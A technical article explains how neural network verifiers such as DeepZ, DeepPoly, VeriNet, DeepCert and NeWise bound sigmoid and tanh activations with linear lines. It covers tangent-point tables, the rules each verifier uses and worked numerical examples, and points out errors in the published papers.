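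Splitting a problem into cases has the same effect, since each case narrows some intervals and usually tightens others later in the network. Training a network for provable robustness, which auto_LiRPA also supports, has this effect too, because every training step changes the weights and therefore nearly every interval.

A tangent table replaces these searches with one batch at the start. It stores a safe tangent point for each endpoint on a grid, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.03. A table that runs to u = 100 has 10,000 entries and takes 80 kilobytes in double precision. Building it with 30 halvings per entry takes 300,000 tests, fewer than one pass over the 12,000 neurons above. After that, each neuron needs only a lookup. Lookups suit graphics processors, which can fetch thousands of entries at once, whereas the halvings in a search have to run one after another.

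### Why the endpoint has to round outwards

The endpoint u usually falls between two grid values, so the table has no exact tangent point for it. The verifier should use the entry for the larger grid value, because a tangent point that is safe for one endpoint is also safe for every smaller positive endpoint.

To prove this, let v be the larger endpoint and d a safe tangent point for it. The tangent at d is on or below the curve at every x up to v. Since u is less than v, this includes every x up to u, so d is also safe for u. In effect, the verifier bounds the curve on [l, v], which contains [l, u].

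It follows that d* moves away from zero as u does. The tangent point for a larger endpoint v is also safe for u. Every safe point for u is at or to the left of u's own d*, so v's tangent point is too. The two tangent points can't coincide, because the endpoint tangent for v doesn't pass through the curve's point at u. The curve minus that tangent is strictly concave between 0 and v, positive at 0 and zero at v, so it is positive at u.

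A very coarse grid with a step of 0.5 makes the effect easy to see. The tangent points for tanh are:

| Endpoint u | Stored tangent point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.245 |
| 1.0 | −0.459 |
| 1.5 | −0.633 |
| 2.0 | −0.770 |

The entries are rounded away from zero to three decimals. For u = 1, d* is −0.4583, so the entry is −0.459 rather than −0.458, which would be on the unsafe side.

Now take u = 0.8, where tanh is 0.664. A verifier could get a tangent point from the table in several ways, and only rounding u up gives a sound line:

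| Method | Tangent point | Height of the line at x = 0.8 | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round u down to 0.5 | −0.245 | 0.744 | no |
| Interpolate between the two entries | −0.373 | 0.667 | no |
| Round u up to 1.0 | −0.459 | 0.598 | yes |

The true d* for u = 0.8 is −0.377. Interpolation comes very close to it but still fails. The gap between neighbouring stored points shrinks as u grows, from 0.214 between the first two entries to 0.137 between the last two, so a straight line between neighbouring entries gives a point too close to zero.

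Rounding to the nearest grid value can also pick the wrong entry. It would pick the right one for 0.8, but would round 0.6 to 0.5.

The same mistake can happen by accident. A typical lookup divides u by the step to find the entry's position, and many languages discard the fraction when converting the result to a whole number. With u = 0.8 and a step of 0.5, the division gives 1.6, the conversion gives 1, and the verifier reads the entry for 0.5. Rounding up fixes this, as does adding 1 after the conversion. Adding 1 also moves endpoints that were already on the grid to the next entry, which is safe but gives a different line from the one the search would have found.

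### When the stored point is outside the interval

The table can also lead a verifier to choose a chord when it needs a tangent. The lower line is the chord if the exact tangent point d* is at or to the left of l, and the endpoint tangent otherwise. But the stored point is usually further left than d*, so it may lie outside the interval when d* is inside.

On the interval [−0.45, 0.8], the true d* is −0.377. This is inside the interval, so the chord is unsound as a lower bound. The table gives −0.459, just outside the interval, so a verifier that compares this value with l will choose the chord. The chord has slope 0.869 and is at −0.361 when x = −0.38, where the curve is at −0.363, so the supposed lower bound is above the curve. The error is only about 0.0016, and a test at a few random points could easily miss it.

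The slope test from the previous section settles the choice without the table. The chord is a sound lower line exactly when its slope is at most f′(l). Here the chord's slope is greater than f′(−0.45) = 0.822, so the chord is not a sound lower line.

The verifier still needs a tangent point. The stored one is sound, because a safe tangent is sound even if it touches the curve outside the interval. If the chord fails the slope test, l is to the left of d* and is therefore also a safe tangent point, so the verifier can get a better bound by using whichever of the two is further right. In the example, this is l = −0.45, whose tangent reaches 0.606 at x = 0.8, slightly closer to the curve than the stored point's 0.598.

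The complete rule for the lower line on a crossing interval [l, u] is then:

1. Compute the chord's slope m. If m ≤ f′(l), use the chord.
2. Otherwise, round u up to the next grid value and read the stored tangent point D.
3. Use the tangent at D or at l, whichever is further right.

The verifier can't make the reverse mistake of using a tangent when the chord is sound. In that case D ≤ d* ≤ l, so the verifier needs a tangent whenever D falls strictly inside the interval.

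Verifiers that adjust their tangent points can also use the stored entry D as a limit. Any tangent point between l and d* gives a sound lower line, so the optimiser can move freely between l and D. A coarse table shrinks this range. For u = 0.8, the exact limit is −0.377, but a table with a step of 0.5 gives −0.459.

### Grid step and looseness

How fine should the grid be? Let v be the grid value just above u, and k the slope of the stored tangent. If the stored point is exact, the line passes through the curve's point at v, so its height at u is f(v) − k·(v − u). The curve is concave between u and v, and it therefore rises by at least f′(v)·(v − u) over that stretch. Combining the two gives

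f(u) − line(u) ≤ (k − f′(v))·(v − u).

For tanh, the difference k − f′(v) is largest near v = 1.8, where it is about 0.517. The line therefore falls below the curve at u by at most about 0.52 times the grid step. The slope of sigmoid at x is a quarter of the slope of tanh at x/2, so for sigmoid the bound is about 0.13 times the grid step.

| Grid step | Entries up to u = 10 | Largest gap at u, tanh | Largest gap at u, sigmoid |
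|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00013 |

A step of 0.01 limits the gap at u to about 0.005. The only drawback of smaller steps is that they use slightly more memory.

Moving the tangent point left widens the gap at u, but it also makes the line less steep, which raises it at the far end. In the worked example, tanh on [−2, 1], both endpoints are on the coarse grid, so rounding up gives the endpoint tangents found earlier, apart from the last decimal. A lookup that always adds 1 would instead read the entry for 1.5, which is −0.633, and the lower line would become 0.686x − 0.126. At x = 1 the line drops from 0.762 to 0.560, but at x = −2 it rises from about −1.69 to −1.50.

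In the two-neuron network y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂), with 0.582x + 0.200 still as the upper line, the substitution becomes

y ≥ 1.372x₁ − 0.582x₂ − 0.452 = 0.79a + 1.954b − 0.452 ≥ −2.15.

The exact endpoint tangent gave −2.53. The inexact table entry gives a better bound on the output because this network reaches its minimum at the end where the endpoint tangent is loosest. A finer table matches the endpoint tangent more closely, but that helps only when the endpoint tangent is a good line.

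### Endpoints beyond the table

Loose intervals in a deep network may extend past the end of the table. Programs commonly use the last entry for any value beyond the end, but here that would round the endpoint inwards. If the coarse table stops at 2 and u is 3, the last entry gives a line that reaches 1.55 at x = 3, although tanh never exceeds 1.

A safe fallback is to run the search for those endpoints alone. A simpler fallback is the horizontal line at f(l), which is sound because the function is increasing, but it is much looser. On [−2, 3], the horizontal line stays at −0.96, while the endpoint tangent reaches −0.10 at the midpoint. Using the horizontal line would add 4.3 to the area.

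It is also cheap to make the table longer, because d* moves very slowly when u is large. For tanh, the equation for d* reduces to

e^(2|d*|) ≈ 2u + 2|d*| − 1,

with an error that shrinks roughly like u·e^(−2u). The distance of d* from zero therefore grows only about as fast as half the logarithm of 2u:

| u | d* for tanh |
|---|---|
| 5 | −1.22 |
| 10 | −1.55 |
| 100 | −2.66 |
| 500 | −3.46 |

The slope of the endpoint tangent is always less than 2/u, so the grid step can grow in proportion to u without making the gap at the endpoint larger. If the grid is uniform up to 10 and each later value is 1% larger than the one before, reaching 1,000 takes only 463 more entries, and the gap stays below 0.02. A uniform grid with a step of 0.01 would need 99,000 entries to cover the same range. The lookup has to take a logarithm to find the right position, but it still rounds u up.

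### One list for both lines and both functions

A general S-shaped function needs two lists, one indexed by u for the lower line and one indexed by l for the upper line. Tanh and sigmoid need only the first list because they are symmetric. To find the tangent point for the upper line, the verifier changes the sign of l, looks up the result as if it were u, and changes the sign of the entry. For l = −1.3 in the coarse table, it rounds 1.3 up to 1.5, reads −0.633, and places the tangent point at 0.633.

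Changing the sign also makes the rounding go in the correct direction. A lower endpoint of −1.3 must be rounded away from zero to −1.5, and rounding its mirror image, 1.3, up to 1.5 does this. Code that keeps two separate lists and rounds every endpoint up would move −1.3 to −1.0 and produce an unsound upper line.

The same list works for sigmoid, because sigmoid is a rescaled and shifted tanh. The verifier halves the endpoint, looks up the tanh entry and doubles it, so a step of 0.01 in the tanh list corresponds to a step of 0.02 for sigmoid. In the sigmoid version of the worked example, the interval is [−4, 2] and the halved endpoints are −2 and 1. The tangent points are 2 × 0.770 = 1.540 for the upper line and 2 × −0.459 = −0.918 for the lower line.

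### Tangent points in software

Software users rarely see these choices. The bound options for auto_LiRPA include five settings for ReLU's lower line, but none for the tangent points of sigmoid or tanh, or for a table's step or range. To find out how the library rounds endpoints or handles very large ones, users have to read the code for the individual functions. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* guide, that code belongs in the auto_LiRPA/operators folder.

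The guide requires anyone adding a new activation function to write a class that computes the function's bounds. If the function is S-shaped and they want endpoint tangents, they have to provide the tangent-point search or table themselves, and they can't rely on the library to detect a lookup that rounds the wrong way.

One comparison can catch most of these errors while the verifier runs. After choosing a lower tangent with a negative tangent point, the code evaluates the line at u. If the result is greater than f(u), the code rejects the line and runs the search. This catches errors from rounding an endpoint down, interpolating between entries or using an endpoint beyond the table. It can't detect a wrongly chosen chord, because a chord always meets the curve at u, so the slope test is still necessary. The comparison takes about as much computation as one halving.

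Some software uses neither a search nor a table. On crossing intervals, the tanh code in boundlab, also written for PyTorch, draws lines through the endpoints with the minimum slope. Its documentation describes the result as sound but not the tightest. It also calls these lines a CROWN relaxation, although CROWN's own rule uses tangent lines through the endpoints, which require a search.

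## How do DeepZ and DeepPoly bound the curve without a search?

Singh and colleagues designed DeepZ and DeepPoly to avoid solving for a tangent point. Both draw a line through each endpoint of the curve, with a slope no greater than the curve's own slope anywhere on the interval. For tanh, this takes only two function evaluations, because the slope at each end is 1 − tanh². The lines stay close to the curve on narrow intervals but are barely better than two horizontal lines on wide ones.

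### The minimum-slope rule

Let λ′ be the smaller of the two endpoint slopes:

λ′ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

The rule draws one line with this slope through each endpoint:

- The lower line is f(l) + λ′·(x − l).
- The upper line is f(u) − λ′·(u − x).

Both lines are sound. The slope of tanh or sigmoid rises until x = 0 and falls afterwards, so on any interval it is smallest at one of the ends. It is therefore at least λ′ throughout [l, u]. The lower line and the curve start together at l, and the curve climbs at least as fast as the line, so the line never gets above it. The upper line and the curve meet at u. Moving left from there, the curve drops at least as fast as the line and stays below it. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues write the first half of this argument as an integral:

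f(x) = f(l) + ∫ₗˣ f′(t) dt ≥ f(l) + λ′·(x − l).

The proof needs the slope to be smallest at an end of the interval. The DeepZ paper's definition of S-shaped functions reverses an inequality, so taken literally it allows functions that don't meet this requirement. The correct condition is f″(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x ≤ x′, where x′ is the point at which the curvature changes sign. The function sinh satisfies the reversed condition, but its slope is smallest in the middle. On [−1, 1] its slope is 1.54 at both ends, and the rule's lower line would be 0.37 above the curve at x = 0. The DeepPoly paper defines S-shaped functions correctly and has the error only in its soundness proof.

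For tanh on [−2, 1], the endpoint slopes are 0.071 and 0.420, so λ′ is 0.071. Rounding the slope down and the intercepts outwards gives the lines 0.07x − 0.825 and 0.07x + 0.692. The unrounded lines enclose an area of 4.54, compared with 1.11 for the endpoint tangents. Horizontal lines at f(−2) and f(1) would enclose 5.18, so using sloped lines reduces the area by only 12%.

The trouble is that the flatter end sets the slope for the whole interval, and tanh is nearly flat at −2. The areas for symmetric intervals show how quickly this happens:

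| Interval | Minimum-slope rule | Endpoint tangents | Horizontal lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| [−1, 1] | 1.37 | 0.22 | 3.05 |
| [−2, 2] | 6.58 | 1.59 | 7.71 |
| [−3, 3] | 11.59 | 3.87 | 11.94 |

On [−0.5, 0.5], the rule's lines enclose 15% of the rectangle between the horizontal lines. On [−3, 3], they enclose 97% of it.

### DeepZ's affine form

If x̂ is the sum of noise symbols that represents a neuron's input, DeepZ writes the output as

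ŷ = λ·x̂ + μ₁ + μ₂·ε,

where λ is the slope of both lines and ε is the neuron's own new noise symbol. The constant μ₁ is halfway between the intercepts of the two lines, and μ₂ is half the vertical gap between them:

μ₁ = ½·(f(u) + f(l) − λ·(u + l))

μ₂ = ½·(f(u) − f(l) − λ·(u − l)).

Singh and colleagues print the second formula without its outer bracket, so that the ½ multiplies only f(u). The area formula in the same paper requires the bracket. A verifier that used the printed version would produce unsound bounds for sigmoid. On [−4, 2], the correct μ₂ is 0.378 but the printed formula gives 0.316, so the upper line reaches only 0.819 at x = 2, where the curve is at 0.881. For tanh on [−2, 1], the printed formula gives 1.13 instead of 0.757, so the bounds are sound but much looser.

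In the two-neuron network y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂), with x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b, each tanh gets its own noise symbol. Both have the same interval and therefore the same λ, μ₁ and μ₂, so the output is

ŷ = λ·(a + 3b) + μ₁ + μ₂·(2ε₁ − ε₂).

Its smallest value is at a = −1.9, b = −0.1, ε₁ = −1 and ε₂ = 1, which gives y ≥ −2.50. Backward substitution with the same two lines gives the same bound. The two methods always give the same bound when the lines are parallel, because choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of a weight has the same effect as setting a noise symbol to 1 or −1.

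The true minimum of y is −0.98, and almost all of the error comes from tanh(x₂). At that corner, x₁ = −2, where the lower line meets the curve, and x₂ = −1.8, where the upper line is at 0.57 but the curve is at −0.95. The bound is still slightly better than the −2.53 from the endpoint tangents, even though those tangents enclose a quarter of the area.

### The condition in DeepZ's optimality theorem

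For a pair of lines with slope λ through the two endpoints, the enclosed area is

A(λ) = (f(u) − f(l) − λ·(u − l))·(u − l).

This shrinks as λ grows, so the best slope is the largest one that is still sound. Singh and colleagues prove that this slope is λ′ and conclude that the minimum-slope rule gives the smallest area.

The theorem covers only parallel pairs whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. With a positive slope, the lower line is lowest at l and the upper line is highest at u, so the lower line must pass through (l, f(l)) and the upper line through (u, f(u)). A lower line steeper than f′(l) would be above the curve just to the right of l, and an upper line steeper than f′(u) would be below the curve just to the left of u. The slope can't exceed either value, so its maximum is λ′. A negative slope is impossible because the lower line would be above the curve at l.

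The theorem is correct, but the paper's introduction states that the lines minimise the area and leaves out the condition. Much smaller areas are possible without that condition. For example, both lines can be parallel to the chord, whose slope on [−2, 1] is m = 0.575. Tanh has this slope at ±0.778, and the tangents there are 0.575x ± 0.205 after rounding. They enclose an area of 1.22.

This pair can also be computed without a search, because m is the slope of the chord between the endpoints and the tangent points are ±artanh(√(1 − m)). The difference f(x) − m·x has the same value at l and u. On a crossing interval, its maximum is at the positive tangent point if that point is inside the interval, and the upper line is then the tangent there. Otherwise the maximum is at the ends, and the upper line is the chord. The minimum gives the lower line in the same way.

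| Parallel pair on [−2, 1] | Slope | Area | Output range | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum slope | 0.071 | 4.54 | −0.96 to 0.76 | −2.50 |
| Chord's slope | 0.575 | 1.22 | −1.35 to 0.78 | −1.88 |

The chord's slope is close to the best possible. The smallest area between two parallel bounds is about 1.19, reached at the slope of the upper endpoint tangent, and finding that slope requires a search.

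For ReLU, Singh and colleagues accepted a wider output range, which they ruled out for sigmoid and tanh. Their ReLU theorem has no condition on the range, and the slope that minimises the area is the chord's slope, u/(u − l). On [−2, 1], the lower line drops to −0.67 at x = −2, although ReLU is never negative. They don't explain why they treated ReLU differently.

*Cert-RNN*, which presents a method for certifying recurrent networks, proposes another zonotope rule for tanh and describes it as tighter than DeepZ's. If tighter means a smaller area, the rule's lines must allow a different output range, because the theorem rules out any improvement within [f(l), f(u)].

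### What the narrow range buys

The range [f(l), f(u)] is the true range of the activation function, so no sound method can narrow it. Keeping this exact range helps when a later neuron depends mainly on a single earlier one. For example, if a network's output is just tanh(x₁), with x₁ in [−2, 1], the minimum-slope lines give the exact lower bound of −0.96, while the pair parallel to the chord gives −1.35, which is lower than tanh can go.

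The slope matters more when a neuron combines several others that share inputs. A line with a slope near zero keeps almost no information about how the output depends on the input, so errors that should cancel add up instead. In the two-neuron network, the pair of lines parallel to the chord gives the better bound by 0.62.

Besides the two lines, DeepPoly stores a numerical lower and upper limit for each neuron, and it requires that the lines never allow a value outside these limits. For ReLU, if the lower line is x itself, DeepPoly has to store l as the lower limit, even though the neuron can't output anything below 0. For sigmoid and tanh, the minimum-slope lines stay within the exact range [f(l), f(u)], so DeepPoly can store that range as the limits.

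The paper's proof of this last point is incomplete because it covers only outputs equal to f(x), and the lines allow other outputs as well. The result is still true because both lines slope upwards, so the lower line is never below its value at l, which is f(l), and the upper line is never above its value at u, which is f(u).

### DeepPoly's lines

In the published reviews of the DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues, one referee asked why the two lines had to form a parallelogram, since a triangle fits ReLU more closely. DeepZ's affine form requires it, but DeepPoly keeps the two lines separate. Its rule for S-shaped functions is:

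| Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | chord | slope λ′ through the point at u |
| u ≤ 0 | slope λ′ through the point at l | chord |
| l ≤ 0 < u | slope λ′ through the point at l | slope λ′ through the point at u |

On a crossing interval, DeepPoly uses the same lines as DeepZ. For tanh on [−2, 1], it therefore encloses the same area, 4.54, and gives the same bound on y.

The two verifiers differ only when the interval is on one side of zero. If l > 0, the curve is flatter at u, so λ′ = f′(u) and both verifiers use the tangent at u as the upper line. If u ≤ 0, both use the tangent at l as the lower line. For the other line, DeepPoly uses the chord, which is a diagonal of DeepZ's parallelogram. The curve lies on one side of this diagonal, so DeepPoly encloses half of DeepZ's area. For tanh on [−2, 0], the area falls from 1.65 to 0.82.

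DeepPoly could have improved on DeepZ for crossing intervals too. Its lines don't have to be parallel, so there is no reason for the flatter end to set the slope of both. Each line can use the slope at its own endpoint, or the chord's slope m if that is smaller:

- The lower line passes through the point at l with slope min(f′(l), m).
- The upper line passes through the point at u with slope min(f′(u), m).

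The chord is a sound lower line when m ≤ f′(l); otherwise, the tangent at l is sound. The same rule gives the upper line, with u in place of l. For tanh on [−2, 1], the lower line is the same as DeepPoly's, but the slope of the upper line rises from 0.071 to 0.420. The area between the lines falls from 4.54 to 2.97, and the bound on y improves from −2.50 to −2.30. The calculation still needs no search and gives the same output range, [f(l), f(u)]. On intervals to one side of zero, both lines match DeepPoly's.

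As of May 2026, the tanh code in boundlab used DeepPoly's original rule on intervals that cross zero. On single-sign intervals, it placed the tangent at the midpoint instead of at an endpoint, as DeepPoly does. On [−2, 0], this reduces the area between the bounds from 0.82 to 0.56, but the lower line drops to −1.18 at x = −2, so the bounds no longer give the exact output range.

BoundLab's zonotope module documentation describes another tanh rule as a minimal-area relaxation and credits it to DeepT, a zonotope verifier for transformers. As with DeepZ, that description needs a condition on the output range unless the rule achieves the smallest area possible with parallel bounds, which is 1.19 on [−2, 1].

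### DeepZ's results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to try to prove local robustness for the first 100 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had six layers and 3,010 hidden neurons. The convolutional network had 4,804 hidden neurons, in two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons.

The authors trained several versions of each network. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. They report these shares of verified images:

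| Network | ε | Sigmoid | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.03 | 74% | 74% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 82% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.0012 | 82% | 46% |

For CIFAR-10, the text gives ε as 0.012, but the plots it refers to end at 0.0012, so 0.012 is almost certainly a misprint.

The average time per image was at most 35 seconds for the fully connected MNIST networks, 22 seconds for the convolutional ones and 90 seconds for CIFAR-10. These times hardly depend on ε, because a sigmoid or tanh neuron needs a new noise symbol whenever its interval is wider than a single point. A ReLU neuron needs one only if its interval contains zero, so larger perturbations add more symbols and slow the proof.

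The difference between sigmoid and tanh is hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the sigmoid network was trained against attacks of strength 0.0078 and the tanh network against attacks of strength 0.0313. Another referee for the paper by Singh and colleagues asked whether the tanh networks were less robust or just harder to verify, and suggested attacking them to find out, but the published paper includes no such attacks.

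Rescaling a tanh network into a sigmoid network converts the minimum-slope lines, just as it converts CROWN's lines, so any difference between the two kinds of network must come from their weights.

### DeepPoly compared with DeepZ

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ and DeepPoly on two fully connected MNIST networks, each with six hidden layers and 3,010 hidden neurons. They trained both networks adversarially and counted only the images that each network classified correctly.

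| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| tanh | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

DeepPoly was also more than twice as fast, averaging at most 15 seconds per image against 35 for DeepZ. The comparison on these networks didn't include CROWN, so the results don't show how many more images a search for tangent points would have verified.

On the tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved that at least 94% of the images were robust, while DeepZ proved this for only 1%. DeepZ's low rate was therefore almost entirely due to loose bounds.

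DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same lines on intervals that cross zero, and backward substitution gives the same bounds as a zonotope when the lines are the same and parallel. Apart from rounding, the large gap between the two verifiers therefore has to start at neurons whose intervals are on one side of zero, where DeepPoly encloses half the area that DeepZ does. Tighter lines in one layer then give narrower intervals in the next, so fewer of those intervals cross zero, and those that still do have steeper endpoint slopes. The paper doesn't report how many neurons in the sigmoid and tanh networks had crossing intervals, although it does for two ReLU networks.

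At ε = 0.03, DeepZ verified 74% of images on a sigmoid network in the 2018 DeepZ paper, but only 23% on one of the same size in the 2019 DeepPoly paper. The most likely cause is that the networks had different weights. The 74% came from a network trained against attacks of strength 0.3, ten times the ε in the test, while the DeepPoly paper doesn't give the strength used for its sigmoid and tanh networks. Leaving out misclassified images can't explain the drop, because a verifier can't prove those images correct, so removing them would raise the percentage.

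## Where should a free tangent point be placed?

The two ends of the curve determine the chord, but many tangent points give a sound line. Most verifiers use a fixed rule that places the tangent point at the middle of the interval, at the point where the curve is parallel to the chord, or at one end of the interval. Each rule minimises a different quantity, and none of these quantities reliably predicts which rule will let a verifier prove more about a whole network.

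### The sound tangent points

In this table, each d* is the endpoint tangent's own tangent point, positive for the upper line and negative for the lower one.

| Interval | Tangent points for the upper line | Tangent points for the lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | any d from l to u | none, use the chord |
| u ≤ 0 | none, use the chord | any d from l to u |
| l < 0 < u | any d from d* to u, or the chord if it is sound | any d from l to d*, or the chord if it is sound |

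A verifier loses nothing by considering only these points, because any other sound upper line is on or above one of these tangents over the whole interval. To see this, take a sound upper line with slope s:

- If one of the permitted tangents has slope s, it is the lowest sound line with that slope. Any lower parallel line would pass below the curve at the tangent point.
- If s is less than f′(u), compare the line with the tangent at u. The line is at least as high at u and less steep, so it is higher everywhere to the left.
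- If s is greater than the slope of every permitted tangent, compare the line with the steepest of them, which meets the curve at l. The line is at least as high at l and steeper, so it is higher everywhere to the right.

For tanh on [−2, 1], the upper tangent point can be anywhere from 0.770 to 1, and the lower one anywhere from −2 to −0.458.

### The midpoint tangent

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) call an upper line optimal if it minimizes the area between itself and the curve. Their verifier, VeriNet, uses the chord when it is sound and otherwise looks for the tangent that minimizes this area.

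On a given interval, this area depends only on the line's height at the midpoint c = (l + u)/2, so the best tangent is the one that is lowest at c. If l ≥ 0, no sound line can be lower than f(c) at c, and the tangent at c has exactly that height, so it minimises the area. Henriksen and Lomuscio get the same result by differentiating the area. They write the tangent point as (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which simplifies to (l + u)/2.

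On a crossing interval, the midpoint c may not be a sound tangent point. As the tangent point d moves right, the height of its tangent at c changes at the rate f″(d)·(c − d). Since f″ is negative for positive inputs, the height falls until d reaches c and rises afterwards. The best upper tangent point is therefore the sound one closest to c, which is max(d*, c). For the lower line, it is min(d*, c).

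For tanh on [−2, 1], the midpoint is −0.5. The upper tangent point stays at d* = 0.770, and the lower one moves from −0.458 to −0.5. This reduces the area between the lines only from 1.113 to 1.111, but it improves the lower bound on y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂) from −2.53 to −2.44.

VeriNet finds d* with another search that stays on the safe side. Starting from u, it draws a line from the curve's point at l to its point at u. The next guess is the positive point where the curve has the same slope as that line, and the search repeats from there. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the guesses move steadily left without passing d*. With l = −2 and u = 1, the first two guesses after u are 0.7784 and 0.7699, and the second matches d* to four decimal places.

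### The tangent parallel to the chord

*Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* (Wu and Zhang, 2021) proposed a different rule for intervals where one of the two lines is the chord. Its verifier, DeepCert, uses the tangent parallel to the chord as the other line. If neither line can be the chord, DeepCert uses the tangents at the two endpoints.

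The parallel tangent minimises the larger of the two gaps between the line and the curve at l and u. As an upper tangent point moves right, the gap at l grows and the gap at u shrinks, so the larger gap is smallest when the two are equal. The line then rises as much as the curve does between l and u, so its slope is the chord's slope m.

This tangent is also always sound. When the lower line is the chord, the whole curve is on or above it. The upper tangent is parallel to the chord and touches the curve, so it is also on or above the chord, and therefore on or above the curve's point at l. A tangent on the positive side that meets this condition is a sound upper line.

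Wu and Zhang describe their lines as tighter than CROWN's on crossing intervals where one line is the chord. This is true by area for tanh on [−2, 0.5], where the upper line is the chord. The area between the two lines is 1.163 with CROWN's endpoint tangent and 0.962 with the parallel tangent. The midpoint tangent gives a slightly smaller area, 0.960. However, CROWN's line is closer to the curve near x = 0.5, so it would be the better choice for a network whose worst case is there.

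DeepCert reuses the code of CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier for convolutional networks, and changes only the bounding lines for the activation functions. The largest increase in certified radius that Wu and Zhang report over CNN-Cert is 76.6%. The new lines probably explain the gains, since the rest of the method is the same.

The parallel tangent would also suit VeriNet's method of passing bounds through a network. For each neuron, VeriNet keeps the lower line and one error term, the largest vertical distance between the two lines. On an interval with l ≥ 0, the lower line is the chord regardless of the tangent point, so the upper line affects the result only through this error, which the parallel tangent minimizes. For tanh on [0, 2], the error is 0.283 with the parallel tangent and 0.342 with the midpoint tangent, which Henriksen and Lomuscio chose to minimize the area between the lines.

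### The tangent at an endpoint

Under both rules, the lines can go outside the activation function's exact range, from f(l) to f(u). When the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, DeepPoly avoids this by using the tangent at the endpoint further from zero.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to every interval with a verifier called NeWise. Its first author is not the Zhang who led the work on CROWN, but its authors include the Wu and Zhang who developed DeepCert. NeWise requires the upper line to pass through the curve's point at u and the lower line through its point at l, then minimises the area. The result is the improved version of DeepPoly's rule from the previous section, where each line is the chord if that is sound, and otherwise the tangent at its own endpoint.

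The idea came from a comparison of VeriNet and DeepCert on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the larger average radius on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other seven, and their averages never differed by more than about 3%. The authors then traced the neurons' intervals through two networks, one where VeriNet certified the larger radius and one where DeepCert did. In each network, the verifier with the larger radius generally had narrower intervals in the later layers. The authors concluded that a rule should keep each neuron's output range as narrow as possible.

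For tanh on [0, 2], the lower line is the chord 0.482x, and the three rules give these upper lines:

| Rule | Tangent point | Upper line | Gap to the curve at 0 | Gap to the curve at 2 | Area between the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1 | 0.420x + 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.218 | 0.559 |
| Parallel to the chord | 0.907 | 0.482x + 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.565 |
| Endpoint | 2 | 0.071x + 0.823 | 0.823 | 0 | 0.823 |

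The equations have rounded coefficients, but the other columns use the unrounded lines. The midpoint and parallel tangents are almost the same line, which fits the small differences between VeriNet and DeepCert. The endpoint tangent is very different. It is exact at x = 2, but at x = 0 its gap is more than twice that of either of the other tangents.

### A smaller area can give a worse proof

Zhang and colleagues built a small network in which the lines closer to the curve give the worse result. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−1, 1], and it has two sigmoid neurons:

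x₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂) and x₄ = σ(x₁ − x₂).

The two output scores are x₅ = 2x₃ + 2x₄ and x₆ = 3x₃ − 5x₄. The first score is always higher if their difference,

x₇ = x₅ − x₆ = 7x₄ − x₃,

is always positive. Both neurons have the pre-activation interval [−2, 2], so both get the same pair of lines under a fixed rule. The pair with the smallest area consists of the two endpoint tangents, which enclose 0.22. NeWise's pair consists of the tangents at −2 and 2, which enclose 1.37, about six times as much.

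Yet the pair with the smallest area gives a range of [−0.075, 6.075] for x₇, which doesn't prove which score is higher. NeWise's pair gives [0.164, 5.836], which proves that the first score is always higher. The paper prints slightly different ranges, [−0.079, 6.073] and [0.177, 5.817], because it rounds the coefficients. The rounding puts NeWise's printed upper line, 0.104x + 0.670, below the curve at x = 2, where the line is at 0.878 and the curve is at 0.881. The unrounded lines still prove the property.

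The cause is visible at the corner of the input region where the lower bound on x₇ is smallest, which is x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1 for both pairs of lines. There the pre-activation of x₄ is −2 and that of x₃ is 0, so the bound is seven times the height of x₄'s lower line at −2, minus the height of x₃'s upper line at 0.

| Lines | x₄'s lower line at −2 | x₃'s upper line at 0 | Lower bound on x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|
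| Smallest area for both neurons | 0.065 | 0.527 | −0.075 |
| NeWise for both neurons | 0.119 | 0.671 | 0.164 |
| NeWise for x₄, smallest area for x₃ | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.307 |
| The curve itself | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.334 |

For x₃, minimising the gap at the midpoint is the right goal, because the worst corner puts its pre-activation at 0, which is the midpoint. For x₄, the worst corner is at the end of the interval, and an error there is multiplied by seven. Minimising area accounts for neither the location nor the weight.

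The mixed choice in the third row is the best possible. Any sound choice of lines gives a bound no higher than its value at this corner. The lower line is at most 0.119 at −2 and the upper line is at least 0.527 at 0, so the bound cannot exceed 0.307. Zhang and colleagues found the same value with a gradient search over the tangent points.

Their appendix has a second counterexample, with arctan. Two sets of bounds use the same upper lines, but one has lower lines closer to the curve. The closer lines give a wider output range, [−2.614, −1.572], than the looser ones, which give [−2.496, −1.572].

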